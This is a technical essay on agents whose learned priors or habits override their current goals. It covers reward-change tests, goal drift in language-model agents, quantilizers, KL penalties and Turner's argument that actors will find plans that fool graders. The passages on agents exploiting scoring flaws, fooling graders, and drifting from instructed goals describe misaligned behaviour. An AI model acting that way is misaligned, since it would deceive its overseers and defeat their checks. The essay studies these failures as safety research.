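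With this buffer, both PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted. A simpler neural agent also adapted on Mountain Car with about 30,000 stored experiences, while the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million and still failed. In a small grid world, agents with large ordinary buffers came close to the best possible reward for a while, then got worse. They did well while they had enough new data about T1 to outweigh the old and had not yet discarded their data about T2. Evaluating them only during that period would have missed the later failure.

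Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead divide the model by grouping states by reward and learning a separate reward predictor for each group. In their tests, the agent had one predictor for T1, one for T2 and one for everywhere else. When a classifier detects an unfamiliar reward, the agent clears the old data for that group and retrains only that group's predictor. PlaNet and Dreamer adapted faster with this method than with the 2023 buffer, even in harder versions of the test where rewards varied randomly and the area around T1 became slippery after the change.

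PlaNet has no value estimate or learned policy that could become outdated, so its recovery is good evidence that errors in its learned model caused its failure. The evidence is weaker for DreamerV2 because it starts its imagined trajectories from states in its replay buffer. A better buffer therefore also lets it retrain its actor and critic across the whole environment.

Like any Dreamer agent, DreamerV2 needs that retraining to pass, and LoCA allows it by letting the agent keep training after the reward changes. PlaNet needs only a corrected reward model to pass.

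The repairs have a narrow scope. In the arm task with fixed targets, the agent needs only about 25 actions to reach one, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues warn that longer tasks may also require better planning. Their definition of a neighbourhood stays fixed after early training, so it could become wrong if the environment's dynamics changed. Alver and colleagues' agent has to detect unusual rewards, which may be harder when rewards shift gradually. Neither group tested its repair on MuZero, whose value estimates and prior could become outdated even if its model were correct.

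### Evidence from newer planners

Later research has mostly tested other kinds of adaptation. The review *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) still relies on Wan and colleagues' results, and concludes that learning a model and searching with it are not enough to show that an agent can revise outdated predictions and keep valid ones. *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Palafox and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) adapts a world model to changes in dynamics, body shape or reward, using a second network that reads a few episodes from the new environment and generates small adjustments to the model. This could let a planner update its world model much faster, but the paper does not test whether a change seen in one place alters behaviour everywhere else.

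*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) comes closer to measuring a bypass. It describes MPAIL2, a robot planner that infers its reward while it learns, so the reward keeps changing during training. At several points, the researchers used the planner's current objective to score the learned policy's plan, the planner's output and the best plan the planner had sampled. While the reward was changing, the policy's plan scored worse than the best sampled plan, and the gap was wider when the reward changed faster. The planner's output scored closer to the best sampled plan.

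All three plans are judged by the same objective, so a mistaken reward alone cannot explain why the policy lagged behind the agent's own current standards. Once the reward stopped changing, the policy caught up and the planner began to do worse, because it outputs an average of good plans, and that average drifted away from the best plan it had sampled. An engineer who ran this comparison only at the end of training would have concluded that the policy was more faithful than the planner.

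### Language models that switch goals

An experimenter can change a language model's goal by editing its instructions, but the model may still follow habits from its training or from earlier in the conversation. Arike, Donoway and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles devaluation in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). They gave a language model a simulated stock portfolio to manage and an overall goal, such as minimising carbon emissions. They instructed it to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission stocks.

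Arike and colleagues measured how much the model invested in line with its original goal after the switch, and how many of the old stocks it failed to sell. They compared both with a run that had no profit phase. All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, much as animals' actions can become habits with practice. Drift also correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns from earlier in the conversation. The models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are far behind current ones, so the amounts of drift are weak evidence about today's agents.

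This test also needs a second measurement, of whether the model detected that the profit phase was over. To do so, the model had to check the fund's size with a tool. A model that kept its old stocks might have detected the change and carried on from habit, or it might have missed the change and still been trying to maximise profit.

### Combining behaviour with internal probes

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure both behaviour and beliefs. They gave gpt-oss-20b a complete text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. Rotating the grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and goal made no significant difference to its performance. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time.

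The model was less reliable when the key had no use. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. In another grid, two routes to the goal were equally short and one contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. This test resembles the check in which every outcome has the same utility, since an ideal planner has no reason to prefer either route. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the stated goal does not always override this association.

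To measure beliefs, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations, recorded before it began to reason. The probes identified around 70% of squares correctly. The researchers then computed the best moves on each reconstructed map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real map were optimal on the reconstructed one. So false beliefs could explain more than half of the mistakes, and a bypass could have contributed to the rest.

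However, the probes capture the model's beliefs imprecisely. Averaged over grid sizes, 87% of its moves were optimal on the real map and only 82.5% on the reconstructed one, so the real map predicted its moves better. Some mistakes that look like bypasses may therefore come from beliefs the probes missed. Other mistakes may match the reconstructed map by coincidence, since two of the four moves are often equally good in an open grid.

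The study did not include a reward-change test. Swapping the start and goal gives the model a new problem, but the model has no trained response to the old goal that it would have to abandon.

### A proposal to run devaluation on AI agents

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes such a test to find out whether people with obsessive-compulsive disorder repeat actions because their habits are too strong or because their knowledge of outcomes is too weak. The first explanation corresponds closely to a bypass, and the second to a defective world model.

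Their design starts with identical copies of an agent. Each copy earns rewards for responding to cues, one with brief training and the other with much more. The experimenter then makes an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent, and tests the copies without feedback. Another copy gets a written account of the training instead of the training itself. This control is necessary because a language model has read about habits and might imitate one. If an agent keeps responding for the worthless outcome, the two explanations predict different results:

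| | Habit too strong | Knowledge of outcomes too weak |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent ignores devaluation | Only after long training | After brief and long training alike |
| Its knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Intact | Impaired |
| Effect of silencing the path from cue to response | It responds to devaluation again | No improvement |

In their paper, Schulz and Scheuber proposed this experiment but did not run it. They instead audited 43 published studies that apply psychiatric ideas to machines, and checked whether language models could predict the results of one study on anxiety. In an earlier preprint, they trained 16 pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its actions. That copy later learned a new task faster in every pair. The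 training half of their design therefore looks feasible, but the earlier experiment tested learned helplessness and did not devalue an outcome.

### Intervening on the path to action

Silencing a path can distinguish between explanations that otherwise predict the same behaviour. Schulz and Scheuber describe a precedent from research on rats that stop trying to escape electric shocks. For decades, two theories of this passivity predicted the same behaviour. Amat and colleagues then silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats that could end their shocks by turning a wheel. The rats still learned to turn it, but a day later they were as passive in a new task as rats that had never had control, which only one of the theories predicted.

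In the two-door example, suppose three agents add to their scores a prior of 0.9 for door L and 0.1 for door R, weighted by 0.7. All three go left after someone swaps the values of coffee and tea. The experimenter then silences the prior by replacing it with equal probabilities.

| Agent | Value it assigns to coffee and tea | Scores of L and R | Choice with equal prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has updated its values and scores | 0.5 and 1 | 0.40 and 0.90 | R |
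| Has not learned of the swap | 1 and 0.5 | 0.80 and 0.45 | L |
| Has updated its values but kept its old scores | 0.5 and 1 | 0.80 and 0.45 | L |

If the agent changes its choice, the prior was bypassing outcome evaluation. If it doesn't, the experimenter still has to find out what the agent believes the drinks are worth, because a false belief and a stored score would both leave the choice unchanged.

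In a neural network without separate components, an experimenter could look for a direct path from beliefs to action by activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of the network into another:

1. Run the network on two situations that differ in a single belief, and record its activations.
2. Run it on the original situation again, but replace the activations that carry the belief with those from the other situation. Hold the activations that carry the scores at their original values.
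3. Compare the action probabilities. If they have changed, the belief has influenced the action without going through the scores.

Finding all the activations that carry the scores is difficult. If another copy of the scores exists elsewhere in the network, the patched belief can change that copy, and ordinary outcome evaluation will look like a bypass. A probe can't resolve this, because it may find information that the network doesn't use. The test can also miss a real bypass, because a patch that changes nothing may have been too weak.

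Arghal and colleagues encountered this last problem in preliminary experiments. They patched gpt-oss-20b with activations from grids in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Patching a single layer, at the positions where their probes had read the map, did not change the model's moves. Patching worked only when they replaced activations in all layers, either at the grid description or just before the model names its move. Such a broad patch would probably replace any scores along with the beliefs, so it could not show which path the influence took.

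Silencing can also damage the network more broadly, so Schulz and Scheuber recommend checking that unrelated abilities survive. They would skip the test for agents whose habits they cannot distinguish from goal-directed planning. In an AlphaZero-style planner, the prior is a separate output, so an engineer can make it uniform without changing the network. In MuZero, different behaviour after this change could also come from model errors that the prior had masked.

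## Whether bypass paths should be removed

A reward-change test can show that an agent has a bypass, but the engineer still has to decide what to do about it. Making the prior uniform or discarding an old value estimate gives the utility function more control over the agent, but can also lead the planner towards plans that it evaluates very inaccurately.

### The case for removal

A bypass can act as a preference that isn't in the utility function. The agent in the two-door example adds 0.7 times its prior to each score, so it behaves as if going left were worth 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.56 more than going right. That is over half the value of its favourite drink. Raymond Douglas's *Optimisation* distinguishes behaviour guided by predictions about how to achieve an outcome from behaviour that some process selected because it achieves the outcome. The agent's scores come from prediction, while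 its prior is left over from training that favoured going left when coffee was worth more.

Changing the utility function doesn't remove this preference. After the swap, R scores 0.50 more than L, but the agent still chooses L. The engineer might raise the value of tea to about 1.07, which is enough to make the agent choose R, but then the utility function contains a hidden correction for the bypass. In another room, where the agent has no habit either way, it would choose tea, whose true value is 1, over a juice worth 1.05.

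The bypass also makes an audit misleading. Someone who reads the new utility function will see that it favours tea and wrongly conclude that the agent behaves accordingly. If the agent later causes an accident, investigators may find that its utility function and world model were both correct. The permitted-set defence offers some reassurance, but only about harms named in a verifier's specification.

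### What a wide search finds

A planner that compares more plans tends to find a better one, but it also tends to overrate that plan by more, because it has more chances to find one whose score is too high. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of ten plans then has an average true value of 1.1 and an average error of 1.1. With a million plans, both averages rise to 3.4.

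Errors can be much more harmful than this. Suppose a warehouse planner gives nearly all plans accurate scores, spread evenly between 0 and 10. One plan in 100,000 scores 1,000 because of a flaw in the scoring, and would cause a serious accident. A planner that compares every plan always chooses one of these flawed plans. A planner that draws ten plans at random and takes the best will choose one about once in 10,000 decisions, so here the weaker search is much safer.

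Learned world models have similar flaws, and He and colleagues found with MuZero that a prior can keep the planner away from them. *FAQ*, an essay on AI systems without built-in goals, points out that exploiting a badly specified target makes a system less useful as well as less safe, so users should often notice that stronger optimisation is giving them worse results. The problem is smaller when the scoring is exact, as when a chess program searches to the end of the game and so cannot find a false checkmate.

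### Quantilizers

If a narrow search can be safer, an engineer may want to limit the search deliberately and know how much protection this gives. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule for setting such a limit in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The designer chooses a base distribution γ over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. The agent, called a quantilizer, ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the base probability, and samples from those in proportion to γ.

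An action in the top fraction therefore has probability γ(a)/q, and every other action has probability 0. (An action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left.) If Q is the quantilizer's distribution, Q(a) is never more than γ(a)/q. Let c(a) be the harm an action does, which must be zero or more. Then

Σₐ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σₐ γ(a) · c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of sampling from the base distribution. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of the base distribution. If people doing the job cause an accident once in 100,000 decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer based on their behaviour causes an accident at most once in 1,000 decisions.

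The warehouse example reaches this limit, because every plan that exploits the flaw lands in the top fraction.

| q | Average value of the harmless plans it chooses from | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the base) | 5.0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 9.995 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.00001 | None left | Certain |

The first tenfold reduction in q brings most of the benefit, but every tenfold reduction multiplies the risk by ten. The benefit would level off more slowly in a task where the best plans are rare and far better than the rest.

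The bound holds whatever the harm is, which also explains why, as MIRI reports, quantilization is optimal among strategies with this guarantee. The harm might come entirely from one action, so to guarantee at most 1/q times the base harm in every case, a strategy has to keep each action's probability at or below γ(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the most utility within those limits by starting with the best actions and giving each its maximum probability until the probabilities add up to one.

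The requirement that harm is never negative matters because good effects could otherwise cancel out harmful ones in the average. If half of the base actions do 10 units of harm and the other half do 10 units of good that the utility function ignores, the average harm is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 could still choose only from the harmful half.

### A deliberate bypass

A quantilizer samples from the top-scoring fraction q of its base distribution instead of always choosing the highest-scoring action. Its choices within that fraction follow the base probabilities, so it fails the separation condition whenever the base distribution reflects something the agent has learned. Suppose the base distribution for the two doors is the old prior, 0.9 for L and 0.1 for R. After the swap, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 always goes right, because R alone fills the top tenth. With q = 0.5, the top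 half consists of R's 0.1 and 0.4 of L's probability, so the agent goes left 80% of the time.

A quantilizer's safety also depends on its base distribution. The bound compares the quantilizer with the distribution it actually samples from, which will often be a network's imitation of people. If people take a dangerous action once in ten million decisions but the network gives it a probability of one in 100,000, a 0.01-quantilizer may take it once in 1,000 decisions. The network's error is tiny in absolute terms, so ordinary tests of imitation would probably miss it.

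MIRI acknowledges in its summary that quantilizers depend heavily on the base distribution and do badly in repeated games, partly because repeated choices can multiply the risk. Suppose that a market crashes only if a trader makes the same strange trade three days in a row, and that the base probability of that trade is one in 1,000 each day. Sampling from the base distribution then causes a crash with probability one in a billion. A 0.01-quantilizer that chooses afresh each day can raise the daily probability to one in ten and the probability of a crash to one in 1,000, which is a million times the base. Quantilizing over whole three-day plans keeps the probability of a crash to at most 100 times the base, but the agent then gets only log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits of selection for all three days.

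The main practical objection to quantilizers is that they apply too little selection to long plans. At q = 0.01, a quantilizer applies about 6.6 bits of selection, which is very little for a plan that takes thousands of bits to specify. Reducing q gives more selection but weakens the safety guarantee at the same rate. Quantilizers are therefore best suited to tasks that people already do fairly well. One advantage is that a quantilizer is unlikely to build a powerful maximiser if the base distribution gives that plan a very low probability, whereas an agent that looks for any good-enough plan might build one.

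A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, called how to train a quantilizer an open problem. A comment on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* suggests an approximation that takes little compute, which is to draw N actions from the base distribution and take the best. Each draw gives an action only one chance to be picked, so no action can become more than N times as likely as it was in the base. The best of 100 therefore has the same bound as a 0.01-quantilizer. Sampled MuZero searches only the actions it draws from its policy, which incidentally gives it some of this protection. But the policy that serves as its base was trained for reward, and nobody has checked that it is safe.

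### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

The more common way to keep an agent near trusted behaviour is to subtract a penalty. The same comment notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's ratings, includes a penalty for diverging from the base model. The trained policy π maximises

Σₐ π(a) · U(a) − β · KL(π, γ)

where γ is now the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution gives each action a probability proportional to γ(a) · exp(U(a)/β), the same form as the distribution behind MPPI.

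Unlike a quantilizer, this rule puts no fixed limit on how much more likely an action can become, so a high enough score overcomes any penalty. In the warehouse, always choosing a plan with a base probability of one in 100,000 has a KL divergence of ln(100,000) ≈ 11.5, so the penalty is 11.5β, while exploiting the flaw gains about 990. With β = 10, the agent exploits it almost every time. Even with β = 100, it does so in 17% of decisions, although the harmless plans it chooses score only 5.08 on average. A penalty strong enough to make accidents rare removes nearly all the benefit of planning.

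If scores are capped at 10, the penalised agent with β = 0.1 causes an accident about once in 1,000 decisions, as the 0.01-quantilizer does, and its harmless plans average 9.90, compared with the quantilizer's 9.95. The quantilizer is still slightly better, as the optimality result implies, but most of the improvement comes from the cap. An engineer who knows the highest score a legitimate plan could earn should probably apply a cap whichever method they use.

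### Turner's argument against optimising evaluations

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. Suppose the grader predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, and training succeeds in making high grades the actor's goal. Plans that fool the grader then serve that goal as well as plans that make diamonds, and in a large enough space of plans, the ones that fool it will score highest. Turner concluded that the actor's goal is a high grade, which doesn't even approximate the goal of making diamonds. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that could withstand an actor of similar intelligence.

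Turner makes the same objection to any agent that searches all possible plans for the highest-scoring one, as the ideal planner does. Such an agent has to spend effort protecting its utility function from its own search. He does not object to grading an agent during training, or to a person thinking of a few plans and picking the one that seems best.

Turner's alternative is an agent whose values guide its thinking. He imagines a mother who can make her child care either about working hard or about her judging that he works hard. A child who cares about her judgement has a reason to deceive her. A child who cares about working hard notices that chatting about a video game will distract him in class, so he finds an excuse to walk away from his friends, without comparing all possible school days. Turner's follow-up, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust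 grading*, argues that values used this way need not withstand plans designed to fool them. The agent isn't searching for such plans, and if it can reflect on its own thinking, it will try to avoid them.

The child counts as having a bypass under the separation condition, because his values rule out most plans before he scores any. Turner's argument therefore supports building some bypasses on purpose.

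Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that the danger is real but doubted that the alternative avoids it. Someone still has to instil the values, and could produce a child who values difficulty itself, and so takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Shah also argued that considering only two or three plans adds no safety on its own, because safety then depends entirely on how the agent came up with them. In his view, a grader only has to be good enough that the actor cannot find its errors, and it could inspect the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan.

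Turner replied that values can be imperfect without causing disaster, just as many people love their mothers without all doing so in one exactly correct way. An agent may accidentally find a plan that exploits flaws in its values, but an actor that wants high grades deliberately searches for such a plan.

KataGo's record supports Turner's doubts about graders, since new adversaries kept finding errors in networks that had already learned to resist earlier attacks. Shah's point about where plans come from matters more for bypasses, however. A policy prior trained on an old goal also narrows the search, but it gives no protection unless the plans it favours happen to be safe. Turner's argument supports limiting the search, but it doesn't show that the limits a network has already learned are good. A quantilizer at least makes the need for good limits explicit, because its bound is only as good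 as its base distribution.

### Whether prediction and planning can be kept apart

Removing bypasses makes sense only if prediction and planning can work as separate processes. The philosophy paper *Prediction and Decision* (2026) illustrates the difference with a player who expects to lose a match and one who decides to throw it. Both players, in some sense, expect to lose, but only the second has made a plan.

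In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues that prediction and planning are different even though the human brain mixes them. He says he can get out of bed by picturing himself doing it and letting the picture, which feels like a prediction but works as a plan, turn into movement. He considers this an accident of biology and thinks proponents of active inference are wrong to see a deep law in it. His counterexample is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, which he says "purely separated prediction from planning, and worked just fine."

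A commenter on the essay accepted this for an agent with a few hypotheses and a few possible actions, but not for large action spaces. A writer cannot compare every possible blog post as a string of characters, so they have to decide on one part at a time, such as which reader to write for and whether to include a certain idea. To choose a reader, the writer has to predict whether the post will include the idea. When they turn to the idea, they have to decide whether to include it. The commenter suspects that other kinds of intelligence would also have to switch between treating the same question as a prediction and as a decision.

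A small example shows what this can cost. Suppose the post would have these values:

| Reader | With the idea | Without the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | 2 |
| Bob | 4 | 6 |

If the writer thinks there is a 20% chance of including the idea, writing for Alice has an expected value of 3.6 and writing for Bob has 5.6. The writer chooses Bob and then leaves the idea out, which is the better choice for Bob. This confirms the prediction that the idea would probably be left out, but the writer has missed the post worth 10. Comparing all four combinations would have found it, but a post with 40 such choices has about a trillion combinations.

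The commenter is right that a planner with limited time needs predictions of its own later choices, and TD-MPC2's value estimate contains one. But this doesn't refute Yudkowsky's narrower claim, because the planner can label these predictions as provisional, keep them separate from its beliefs about the outside world, and recompute them when the utility function changes. It would still sometimes choose Bob, but it would no longer do so just because an earlier utility function favored him.

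A March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong gave a different reason for separation, which is that goals corrupt forecasts. The post describes people who refuse to imagine futures that lack something they want, and who are then unprepared when one of those futures arrives. It recommends predicting as neutrally as possible, making only the decisions that are due now, and trusting one's future self with the rest. The evidence is informal, based on the author's observations of themselves and other people. The advice also doesn't solve the commenter's problem. Trusting a future self still requires predicting what that self will do, which the post says people do by consulting a model of themselves. The writer who chose Bob could have done so while following this advice perfectly.

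Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) questions the utility function instead, proposing that an agent's goal is the same type of model as its world model, but describes how the agent wants the world to be. A utility function can score any possible world but usually depends on a few simple features. A goal-model can describe a cathedral in detail, including how its parts fit together, without specifying how much worse each alternative would be. The agent then acts like a guided rocket, which keeps correcting its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be. Ngo calls the idea inchoate and accepts that an agent far from its goal, such as a student who wants to run a large company, has to choose between plans first.

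An agent with a goal-model still keeps its beliefs separate from its goals, and an engineer could in principle replace the goal-model. But if the agent has no scores, the separation condition doesn't apply as stated, and an auditor would need another way to distinguish a correction towards the goal from a habit.

A comment on *On Goal-Models* describes the decision transformer, a working example of an agent without a utility function. It learns to predict the behaviour of agents in recorded games. To make it act, someone specifies an outcome, such as winning, and the model samples an action from its predictions for games that ended that way. This takes little compute and works fairly well, but according to the comment, the model doesn't reliably pick the action most likely to bring about the outcome.

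To see why, suppose the recorded agent in the two-door example went left 90% of the time. If someone asks the model for tea, it goes right, because only the right door ever led to tea. If they ask for any drink, it goes left with probability (0.9 × 0.8)/(0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 89%, although the right door leads to a drink 90% of the time and the left door only 80%. The model's predictions include the recorded agent's habits, so it has a bypass even though it has no separate prior to remove.

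### Engineering compromises

An engineer does not have to choose between keeping a shortcut and deleting it. Four measures leave most of the speed in place.

| Measure | What it restores | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Let the prior fade as the search goes on | Control by the scores, for actions the search has tried | More simulations, and less protection from the planner's own errors |
| Evaluate some unlikely actions every time | A score for actions the prior would exclude | Part of the search budget, spent where the model is often least accurate |
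| Retrain values whenever the utility changes | The new goal's influence beyond the horizon | Computing time, and records that include whatever the new goal depends on |
| Log how often search overrules the prior | Nothing in behaviour, but evidence for auditors | Storage, and some much longer searches for comparison |

AlphaZero's prior already has less influence on the choice of move as the search continues. This suits a program that plays by exact rules, but in the warehouse it would remove the prior's protection just as the search became wide enough to find the flaw.

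Forced evaluation removes the long wait for a move's first visit. With 30 legal chess moves and 800 simulations, evaluating every move three times uses 11% of the simulations. In the earlier example with priors of 0.999 and 0.001, it would show at once that B was worth 0.9, instead of after up to 162,000 simulations. Forced evaluation would not have helped the five-heap Nim player, whose value network probably undervalued the winning move. For the simulated humanoid, the planner could evaluate only a random sample of the unlikely actions.

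Retraining the value function matters most after a change of goal, because more search near the root cannot correct a value estimate beyond the horizon. The engineer should retrain the policy at the same time and discard any plan carried over from the old goal. Until the new values are ready, the agent will still partly pursue the old goal unless it stops or plans over a longer horizon.

Logging how often search overrules the prior takes little computation, but the results are easy to misread. If search overrules the prior in 2% of decisions, the prior may be excellent or the search may be too weak to correct it. To find out which, an engineer could repeat one decision in 1,000 with a uniform prior and 100 times as many simulations, which adds 10% to the total computation. Suppose that after a change of goal, the long searches differ from the prior in 30% of cases, while the ordinary search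 overrules it in only 3%. If the world model is sound, the prior is causing the agent to act against its current utility function in about a quarter of its decisions. If the model is learned, some of the difference may instead come from errors in the model that the long searches found.

It would also help to stop using one network for both speed and caution. A learned prior could set only the order in which the planner examines actions, as in alpha-beta search, while a separate base distribution limits how far the planner may depart from trusted behaviour. If the goal changed, the engineer would retrain the prior and leave the base distribution alone. Auditors could then examine the base distribution as a stated safety rule, alongside the utility function. Records of human work could supply it for jobs that people have done many times, but for a job that nobody has done, the designer would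 have to justify it in some other way.
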